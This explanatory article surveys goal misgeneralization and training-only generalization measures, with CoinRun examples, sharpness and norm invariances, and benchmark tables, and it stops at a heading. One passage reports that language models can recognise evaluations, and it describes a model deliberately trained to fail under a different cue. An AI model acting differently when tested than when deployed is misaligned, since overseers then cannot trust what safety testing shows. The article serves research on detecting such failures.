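# Can training-only signals reveal whether a model learned the intended rule or a proxy?

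## What separates memorizing, learning a proxy and learning the intended rule?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it scores well on a set of training examples. Many settings of the weights can score equally well on those examples but give different answers on other inputs. With some settings, the network has memorized the examples. With others, it has learned the intended rule, or a proxy, which is a different rule that agrees with the intended one on the training data. Researchers have proposed dozens of training-only signals, which are numbers computed from just the weights and the training data, to predict generalization. Generalization means performance on inputs the network did not see in training. It matters for AI safety whether these signals can also distinguish the three cases, because a network that learned the wrong rule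 can pass the tests its developers think to run.

The best-known case of learning a proxy comes from CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level from a random seed. The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles and moving enemies, and earns a reward only by touching the single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random accessible places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and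 ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, since agents were rewarded only for getting the coin. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so an agent that headed for the end got as much reward as one that headed for the coin.

### Three ways to fit the training data

Memorization means fitting the training examples individually, without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. CoinRun agents tend to memorize when they train on too few levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and some gap remained even at 16,000.

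The intended rule is the input-output rule or goal that the designers wanted the model to learn. A proxy, or shortcut, is a different rule that agrees with the intended one on the training distribution (the source of the training examples) but differs elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could tell them apart: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple three-layer network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer matched the category. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut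 because its architecture treats all positions in an image alike, so the outcome depended on the network's design as well as the data.

Proxies of this kind also appear outside toy problems. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the same argument, describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

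A distinguishing input is one on which the intended rule and a proxy give different answers. The three kinds of learner score as follows.

| | Training data | Fresh in-distribution data | Distinguishing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | High | Low | Low |
| Proxy learner | High | High | Low |
| Intended-rule learner | High | High | High |

The middle column represents an ordinary test set, which contains examples from the same source as the training data, held back until training is over. Such a test detects only memorization. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that no amount of testing on this kind of data can distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

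The right-hand column is harder to fill in than it looks, because a changed input may not distinguish the proxy from the intended rule. For agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinguishing level as one where some policy (a way of choosing actions) is optimal for the proxy goal but not for the true goal. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

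Many CoinRun levels with a moved coin don't distinguish the intended rule from the proxy in practice, because the coin still lies on the agent's way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 random-coin levels. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's result is weak evidence of partial success. Its small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

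### Goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun result is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a loss of competence, using a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in wrong orders, the agent followed that bot skilfully, even though its observations included its past reward, and incurred so many penalties that it would have scored better by standing still.

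An exact definition of goal misgeneralization needs a test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Here p_agt(τ) is the trajectory's average probability under agents that pursue various reward functions, and p_dev(τ) is its average probability under "devices", policies that map observations to actions without optimizing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

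In a test on constructed trajectories in a small grid world, the calculated probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for trajectories that headed for the goal's old position and 0.0674 for trajectories that wandered at random until they met a memorized path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser test that also covers models trained without reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task, but its actual behaviour must fit some other goal. The model doesn't have to represent any goal internally.

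In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of the definition, in which the agent acts optimally for the training objective on the training distributions, but on new ones it acts optimally for a different objective and its behavior is "very suboptimal" for the original. The definition sets no fixed threshold for "very suboptimal", so that is left to judgment. Similarly, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally specify what counts as low reward.

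All of these definitions refer to behaviour in the new setting, so a signal computed before deployment can be used to predict goal misgeneralization but not to observe it.

A proxy can also disagree with the intended goal in some training situations. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. The training data was enough to distinguish the two goals, since apples gave reward and shields never did. But in short episodes, preferring shields reduced the agent's reward too little for training to remove the preference.

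Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general form of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of training, some policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy outright in deployment.

### What counts as training-only

A training-only signal may use the weights, the training data with their labels, and the training run, including its loss curve and optimizer settings. It may not use held-out labels or inputs from deployment. Excluding held-out labels is standard in the literature. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) treats a complexity measure as a function from a hypothesis and a training set to a non-negative number. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) allows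 a measure to depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on a validation set, meaning labelled examples held back from training.

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) ran a contest to predict a network's generalization gap, which is its error on new in-distribution data minus its error on the training data. Each entry was a program that took a trained image classifier and its training set and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger gap.

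Ruling out unlabelled deployment inputs is less common, but Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for CoinRun shows why it matters. Their system first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and derived two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on random-coin levels with the chosen function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The system used no reward from the new levels, but it learned from them the decisive fact that a coin can be somewhere other than at the end.

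In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, in one or two stages, and recorded which of two objects each agent went for in 276 new environments. The training reward did not constrain these choices, but they were fairly coherent. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Brown and Young then fitted a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks. Predicting a new agent's preferences requires only its training history, but fitting the model required test results from many other agents, and the prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the new agent resembles them.

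### Why look for a signal before testing

Developers have little need for a training-only signal if they already know which inputs distinguish the intended rule from the proxy, because they can add those inputs to training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin moved. This fix requires someone to think of moving the coin.

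Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate part of that search by letting an adversary choose levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Their method assumes that developers can generate distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour in them. They note that other assumptions may be necessary if every level accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing.

Sometimes people can produce the inputs but cannot label them. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two rules give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and nobody can label that code.

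Testing a model on inputs where the proxy and the intended rule differ may also be unsafe or uninformative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system behaves as intended during training and safety testing but not once deployed. An autonomous system with wide access could then do real damage on the first input that distinguishes the two rules.

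Staged tests help less if the model can recognize them, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, cite extensive evidence that leading language models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. To show what could follow, they also built a small model and first taught it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions tagged A and refused those tagged B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions tagged A then raised accuracy on A from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy on B from 0.40 to zero, although the questions under the two tags were identical. The experiment shows that training scores can improve while the model fails completely under a different cue, but because the researchers built in the failure deliberately, it provides little evidence about how often such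 failures happen naturally.

### Was a rule learned, which rule, and was it the intended one?

Work on generalization often runs these questions together, and a signal that answers one of them may be useless for the others.

The generalization gap roughly measures whether a network learned any rule that carries over beyond its training data, and most proposed signals aim to predict this gap. Jiang and colleagues justified their 2020 competition partly by the need for self-driving cars to handle new environments and shifts in the data, but they scored entries on how well they predicted the gap between training and validation accuracy within each dataset. An entry that predicted this gap perfectly would detect an agent that had memorized its levels. It would miss the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level, because that agent's gap on ordinary levels can be as small as that of an agent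 that seeks the coin.

Finding out which rule a network learned is harder, even for someone free to run experiments. The CoinRun agents might have been moving right or heading for the wall that marks the end of each level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which favours "move right". Yet the same training run had produced a different proxy in the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

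If a model is simple enough, inspecting it can replace such experiments. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose whole policy was a readable decision tree. The agent had solved a grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner, and the tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. Networks with millions of weights can't be read this directly, and a signal that reduces them to one number discards most of the information that would identify the rule.

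Whether the rule was the intended one depends on what the designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as being "in the eye of the beholder". In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. The agent had misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The network, its training data and its behaviour are the same in both cases.

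## Which signals can be read without held-out labels?

Most training-only signals come from attempts to explain why networks with more weights than training examples generalize at all. The capacity of a class of models is roughly the largest number of randomly labelled examples that some model in the class can fit. If a model fits far more examples than its class's capacity, the fit is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model should also do well on new data from the same source. Counting weights doesn't give a useful capacity for neural networks. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that an architecture that generalizes well from real labels can also fit random labels perfectly. Theorists therefore looked for quantities that depend on the particular weights that training found, and nearly all of their arguments concern the generalization gap.

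### Weight norm, path norm and spectral norm product

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖ = √(Σ wᵢ²). Computing it takes one pass over the weights and no data. In linear models, bounding this norm limits capacity regardless of the number of weights, so researchers expected something similar in deep networks.

In a deep network, the effect of a large weight depends on the layers before and after it. Capacity bounds therefore multiply norms across layers. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_d, one bound grows with the product of 4‖Wᵢ‖²_F over the d layers, where ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the weight norm of layer i.

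The path norm follows each route from an input to an output through one unit per layer, multiplies the weights along it, and combines the results:

path norm = √( Σ over paths of Π over the path of wᵢ² )

A large network has too many paths to list. But if the network uses ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, and biases are left out, a single pass gives the same sum. This involves squaring every weight, feeding in a vector of ones and adding up the outputs.

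The spectral norm of a matrix, ‖Wᵢ‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. A network with a small product can't change its output abruptly between similar inputs, as it would have to do to memorize random labels. But the capacity bound that follows from this smoothness alone grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it doesn't give a useful guarantee. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* gives a better bound, proportional to the product of hᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂² over the layers, where hᵢ is the number of units in layer i.

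Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, add a function norm, computed from the network's outputs rather than its weights. They run the network on a fixed set of reference inputs, subtract each input's average class score from its class scores, and take the square root of the sum of the squared results. The norm counts as a training-only signal if the reference inputs come from the training set.

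### Normalized margin

Norms are hard to interpret by themselves because they depend on the scale of the weights. Dividing every weight in a ReLU network by the same number shrinks its outputs but changes none of its classifications, so a network can have an arbitrarily small norm and the same error. Training often increases the norm, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the network grows more confident and approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the norm mostly reflects how long training continued, and it also changes differently under different optimizers.

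Comparing the norm with the margin corrects for this. On a training example x with correct label y, the margin is

γ(x) = f(x)[y] − max over j ≠ y of f(x)[j]

where f(x)[j] is the network's score for class j. The smallest margin in the training set would depend too much on a single odd example, so Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile, and *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* uses the 5th. Either takes one pass over the labelled training data.

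A common normalized margin is γ / Π‖Wᵢ‖₂. In a ReLU network with d layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies both the margin and the spectral norm product by c^d, so their ratio stays the same. To change the network's answer on an example with margin γ, an input must move by at least γ / (√2 · Π‖Wᵢ‖₂). When the normalized margin is large, most training examples are therefore far from every decision boundary, and the capacity bounds above, which all have γ² in the denominator, are smaller.

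### Sharpness

Sharpness measures how much the training loss L rises when the weights change slightly. The worst-case version takes the largest rise over all changes up to some radius ρ, while the average-case version adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

worst-case sharpness = max over ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ν) − L(w)

average-case sharpness = E[L(w + ν)] − L(w), with ν ~ N(0, σ²I)

For small changes around a minimum, the average-case and worst-case values depend only on the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The average-case value is about (σ²/2) · trace(H), and the worst-case value is about (ρ²/2) times the largest eigenvalue of H. With millions of weights, H is too large to write down, but software can multiply it by a vector in roughly the time of a few gradient computations. Cheng and colleagues estimate the trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages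 vᵀHv over random vectors v, and the largest eigenvalue with Lanczos iteration, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by H.

At larger radii, the loss surface no longer looks like a simple bowl, so the Hessian doesn't determine how much the loss rises. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure rises in loss directly at a finite noise scale. Finding the worst case at these radii requires a search for the weight change that raises the loss most. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, ran this search by gradient ascent and found that 20 steps were typically enough.

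Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalize because they have short descriptions. If the loss hardly changes when the weights do, a few digits per weight are enough to specify the solution, and a solution with a short description has less room to store individual examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe another intuition, which extends to out-of-distribution data. If the test loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss surface, a flat minimum should still have low test loss. But a change of distribution may not act like a small shift.

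### One function, two sets of weights

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can compute f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x). If w₁ and w₂ both start at 1, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 doesn't change the function. The output is still 0.1 · 10x = x for positive x and zero for negative x, so the network must generalize equally well.

The summed squares of the weights nonetheless go from 1 + 1 = 2 to 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. Sharpness can change just as much, as with the single training point x = y = 1 and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Both settings fit this point exactly. At any exact fit, the second derivative is w₂² in the direction of w₁ and w₁² in the direction of w₂. The Hessian trace is their sum, so it also goes from 2 to 100.01. The top eigenvalue does too, since this Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

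*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that for any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian, there are other weights that compute exactly the same function but have an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue. Worst-case sharpness can be inflated just as easily. If the first layer is shrunk until its norm equals the radius ρ and the second is enlarged to compensate, the weight changes allowed within that radius include setting the first layer to zero, which makes the output constant.

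Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region fails in a different way, because this volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network. In the example, the low-loss settings form an endless strip of infinite area along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Dinh and colleagues accept that flatter minima found by standard training often generalize better. Their proofs show that flatness can't be the whole explanation, though training may rarely produce the extreme copies.

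Several signals don't change under the rescaling in this example. The path norm and the product of spectral norms are both 1 × 1 = 1 before it and 10 × 0.1 = 1 after. The margin and the function norm also stay the same because they depend only on the outputs.

Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by rescaling because it makes each weight's permitted change proportional to the weight's size. The corresponding Hessian is diag(|w|) · H · diag(|w|), and its trace in the example is w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁² = 2 at both settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function, including those that arise from normalization and attention layers.

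Path norm and adaptive sharpness also stay the same when a single hidden unit is rescaled, but the spectral norm product can change. For example, with two hidden units, W₁ equal to the 2 × 2 identity matrix and W₂ = (1, 1), the spectral norm product is √2, or about 1.41. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to about 10.05.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of the outputs. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its scores drives both the cross-entropy loss and its adaptive sharpness toward zero. Dividing each input's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss removes this effect. Dinh and colleagues also argued that an arbitrary change of coordinates for the weights, not just rescaling, can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others. Adaptive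 sharpness does not correct for this in general. Software choices matter for the same reason. For example, Jiang and colleagues merged batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, into the preceding layer before computing any measure.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and compressibility

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") connect norms and sharpness. They concern a randomized network with weights w + ν, where ν is random noise. Before seeing the training data, one fixes a prior P, which is a probability distribution over weights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

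expected error ≤ training error of w + average-case sharpness + 4√( (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / n )

with sharpness measured in the same units as the error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noisy weights from the prior, or the cost of describing them to someone who knows only the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance σ² as the noise, KL equals ‖w‖² / (2σ²).

With more noise, the weights take fewer bits to describe because fewer of their digits matter, but the sharpness term increases. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* uses this trade-off to argue that neither the norm nor sharpness alone controls capacity, and that researchers should consider the two together.

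Rescaling can change the Gaussian bound. In the two-weight example, KL grows from 1/σ² to about 50/σ², and for small noise the sharpness term also grows fiftyfold. Dinh and colleagues attribute the confusion over flatness to this. KL stays the same when the same change of coordinates applies to both the noisy weights and the prior, but it can change when the network is rescaled and the prior is not.

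Compressibility fits into the same framework. If we choose a code for networks in advance and give a network whose code is K bits long a prior probability of 2^(−K), then KL equals K · ln 2. If the compressed network makes no training errors, a tighter form of the bound limits its error on new data to 2(K · ln 2 + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this limit falls below 100% only if the network fits into about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. An ordinary image classifier is tens of megabytes. A useful guarantee therefore requires either drastic compression or a careful search for noise that the network tolerates. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, credit Dziugaite and Roy with making the search work in 2017, and describe compression bounds from 2022 as the tightest so far. Compressed size also has an invariance problem, because it depends on the code, and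 a poor compressor can miss regularities that a better one would find.

Zhang and Louis favour an error bound that doesn't depend on the trained weights. It depends mainly on the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a function that fits the training set, and the bound gets smaller as that probability rises. Rescaling the weights or changing the optimizer doesn't affect it. But it has the same value for every network with the same architecture and training data, so it can't distinguish a network that learned a proxy from one that learned the intended rule.

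### The local learning coefficient

The volume of the low-loss region depends on how one scales the weights, but the rate at which it shrinks does not. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses this rate as a signal. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) behaves like c · ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

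Halving a small tolerance ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. For a bowl-shaped loss such as w₁² + w₂², λ is half the number of weights, in this case 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is flatter around zero, λ is ¼. Neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the function, so their LLC can be far below half the number of weights. Statisticians call such models singular, and the LLC comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory.

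In the rescaling example, λ is ½ at both settings because the loss rises only across the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at the rescaled setting, which changes the constant c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss.

Watanabe's free energy formula explains why the LLC should matter for learning:

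F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

- F, the free energy, is minus the logarithm of the total weight that Bayesian learning gives to networks near the minimum. A lower F means that learning favours that region more.
- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average training loss at the minimum, so n · L is the total misfit to the data.
- λ · log n is the penalty for complexity. It grows much more slowly with n than the misfit does.

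The full formula also has a log log n term and a remainder that stays bounded.

Suppose that one solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than another but an LLC lower by 10. This simpler solution has the lower free energy while 0.01 · n is less than 10 · ln n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. With more data, the more accurate solution has the lower free energy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes such switches between solutions as phase transitions and extends the theory to agents. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the formula favours the one with the lower LLC, which may be a proxy.

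The theory is rigorous only for Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that the LLC plays a similar role in ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but say it is unknown whether its link with generalization holds in that setting.

To estimate the LLC, a sampler starts at w* and takes gradient steps on small batches of training data, with random noise at each step and a pull back toward w*. The estimate is

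(n / ln n) × (average training loss of the sampled weights − training loss at w*)

Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) resembles measuring average-case sharpness, but the loss surface shapes the noise, whereas PAC-Bayes calculations usually assume Gaussian noise. The LLC's definition uses the expected loss on the whole data distribution, but the estimator substitutes the training loss. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this substitution in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and whose LLCs are known from theory. Their estimates matched the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true LLC of ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between models that share most of their setup.

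The sampler can need many passes through the data to converge. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples. The method can also define the region by how much the network's output probabilities change, so it can be used far from a minimum.

A low LLC is widely read as low complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says it indicates "lower effective local complexity" and notes that the LLC can distinguish models with similar training losses. But this complexity depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has an LLC of ½ and the lookup table only 1/16, so in this model the memorized table counts as simpler.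 They consider the example contrived and think real networks may behave better, but leave that as an open problem.

### The power-law exponent of the weight spectrum

Another signal, the eigenvalues of WᵀW / N for a layer's N × M weight matrix W, can be computed without data or a loss function. Random matrix theory predicts where these eigenvalues would fall if the entries of a large W were independent random numbers. For a square matrix whose entries have variance σ², nearly all would lie between 0 and 4σ². Training introduces correlations between the weights, which typically produce a tail of larger eigenvalues whose density falls off as a power law, ρ(μ) ~ μ^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail and stronger correlations.

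Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe the standard procedure, which an open-source tool called WeightWatcher automates. The program picks a starting point μ_min for the tail so that the fitted curve matches the data as closely as possible. In its basic form, the estimate from the k eigenvalues above that point is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(μᵢ / μ_min)

Multiplying the whole layer by a constant leaves α unchanged, because α depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, but rescaling individual units can change it. The fit is also sensitive to μ_min, because setting it too high leaves too few eigenvalues and gives too large an exponent. If the whole spectrum follows a power law, as in one small transformer that Prakash and Martin trained on modular addition, the fit to the tail becomes unreliable.

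According to this theory, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is close to random, and values below 2 indicate overfitting. Values between these limits go with better generalization, and 2 is ideal. The theory borrows from statistical physics and treats each layer as reaching an equilibrium when the model generalizes best. Its proponents call it semi-empirical, and it links α to error less directly than a proved bound would.

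The same theory predicts that "correlation traps" are harmful. To look for them, the tool shuffles the entries of W, which should destroy all correlations, and counts the eigenvalues that still lie far outside the range expected for a random matrix. These outliers suggest that some individual weights are anomalous.

### Requirements and invariances

In the table, layer rescaling means multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next layer by the same constant, as in the example above. Unit rescaling multiplies the incoming weights of one hidden unit by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant.

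| Signal | What it needs | What leaves it unchanged | Supposedly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Weights | Neither kind of rescaling | Low |
| Path norm | Weights | Layer and unit rescaling | Low relative to the margin |
| Spectral norm product | Weights | Layer rescaling | Low relative to the margin |
| Function norm | Weights, reference inputs | Any change that preserves the function | Low |
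| Normalized margin (spectral) | Weights, labelled training data | Layer rescaling, change of output scale | High |
| Hessian trace, top eigenvalue, plain sharpness | Weights, labelled training data | Neither kind of rescaling | Low |
| Adaptive sharpness | Weights, labelled training data | Layer and unit rescaling; output scale too if scores are normalized | Low |
| PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise | Weights, labelled training data, prior | Neither kind of rescaling | Low |
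| Compressed size | Weights, a code, training data to check accuracy | Depends on the code | Small |
| Bound from randomly drawn weights | Architecture, labelled training data | Any change to the trained weights | Low |
| LLC | Weights, labelled training data | Any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss | Low, at equal training loss |
| Exponent α | Weights | Layer rescaling | Close to 2 |
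| Correlation traps | Weights | Layer rescaling | None |

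## How well do these signals predict error on new data?

To test a generalization measure, researchers train many networks, compute the measure for each one, and check whether networks with higher values have larger errors on new data. Most theoretical bounds exceed 100% error, so their values are useless as predictions, but they might still rank networks correctly. The usual score is therefore a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A perfect measure has a τ of 1, random guessing gives about 0, and a measure that reverses every pair has a τ of −1. At a τ of 0.5, the measure orders three in four pairs correctly.

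### Over 10,000 small image classifiers

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, covering more than 40 measures. They varied seven training settings: batch size, learning rate, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), and the network's depth and width. They gave each setting three values and trained a convolutional network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With five repetitions and a further run on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

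The researchers trained each network until its training loss reached about 0.01 and discarded the few that never got there. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test performance. They left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalize better but often can't reach such a low training loss, so any measure that reflected the loss would have seemed to predict generalization.

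A τ computed over all the networks can still be misleading. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly but ranks networks of equal depth at random. In their collection, it would have a τ of 0.362, close to the path norm's 0.373.

They therefore added a granulated score, Ψ. For batch size, for example, they sorted the networks into groups of three that differed only in batch size, computed τ within each group, and averaged the results. This gives a score ψ for batch size. Repeating the procedure for the other settings gives seven scores, and Ψ is their mean:

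Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The depth-only measure has a Ψ of just 0.11, because it is uninformative for six of the seven settings.

The table shows results for the 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks. A positive score means that higher values of the measure went with larger generalization gaps, as theory predicts.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
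| Bound from worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Inverse of the margin, not normalized | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
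| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness measures did best. The top one in the table depends on how far the weights can move, each in proportion to its size, before training error reaches 10%. Its Ψ is slightly higher than the last row's, which comes from ranking networks by their true gap after adding noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. So sharpness orders networks about as well as a rough measurement of the gap would when only one setting changes, but much worse when the networks differ in several settings at once.

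The spectral norm bound was wrong more often than right for all seven settings, so networks that it rated as simpler tended to have larger gaps. For example, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Someone who knew about this reversal could still use the measure, but the theory behind the bound predicts the opposite relationship, and most of the information in the measure concerned depth.

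Much of the path norm's score also comes from depth, for which its ψ is 0.934. Its ψ averages only about 0.21 over the other six settings.

Jiang and colleagues also scored rules of thumb, such as "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap". These rules need only the training settings, so they count as training-only signals. The table compares them with the best sharpness measure.

| Setting that changes | Rule of thumb | Best sharpness measure |
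|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.148 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.824 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.570 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.269 |
| Optimizer | −0.055 | 0.297 |

The rules average 0.59 and the sharpness measure averages 0.52. When only one setting changed, a developer who knew how each network had been trained would therefore have gained little from measuring sharpness. Sharpness always yields a prediction, even when two settings change in ways that should have opposite effects, a case the rules don't cover.

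Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only convolutional classifiers on two image datasets, and that the networks were small compared with those used in practice.

### Scoring by the worst case

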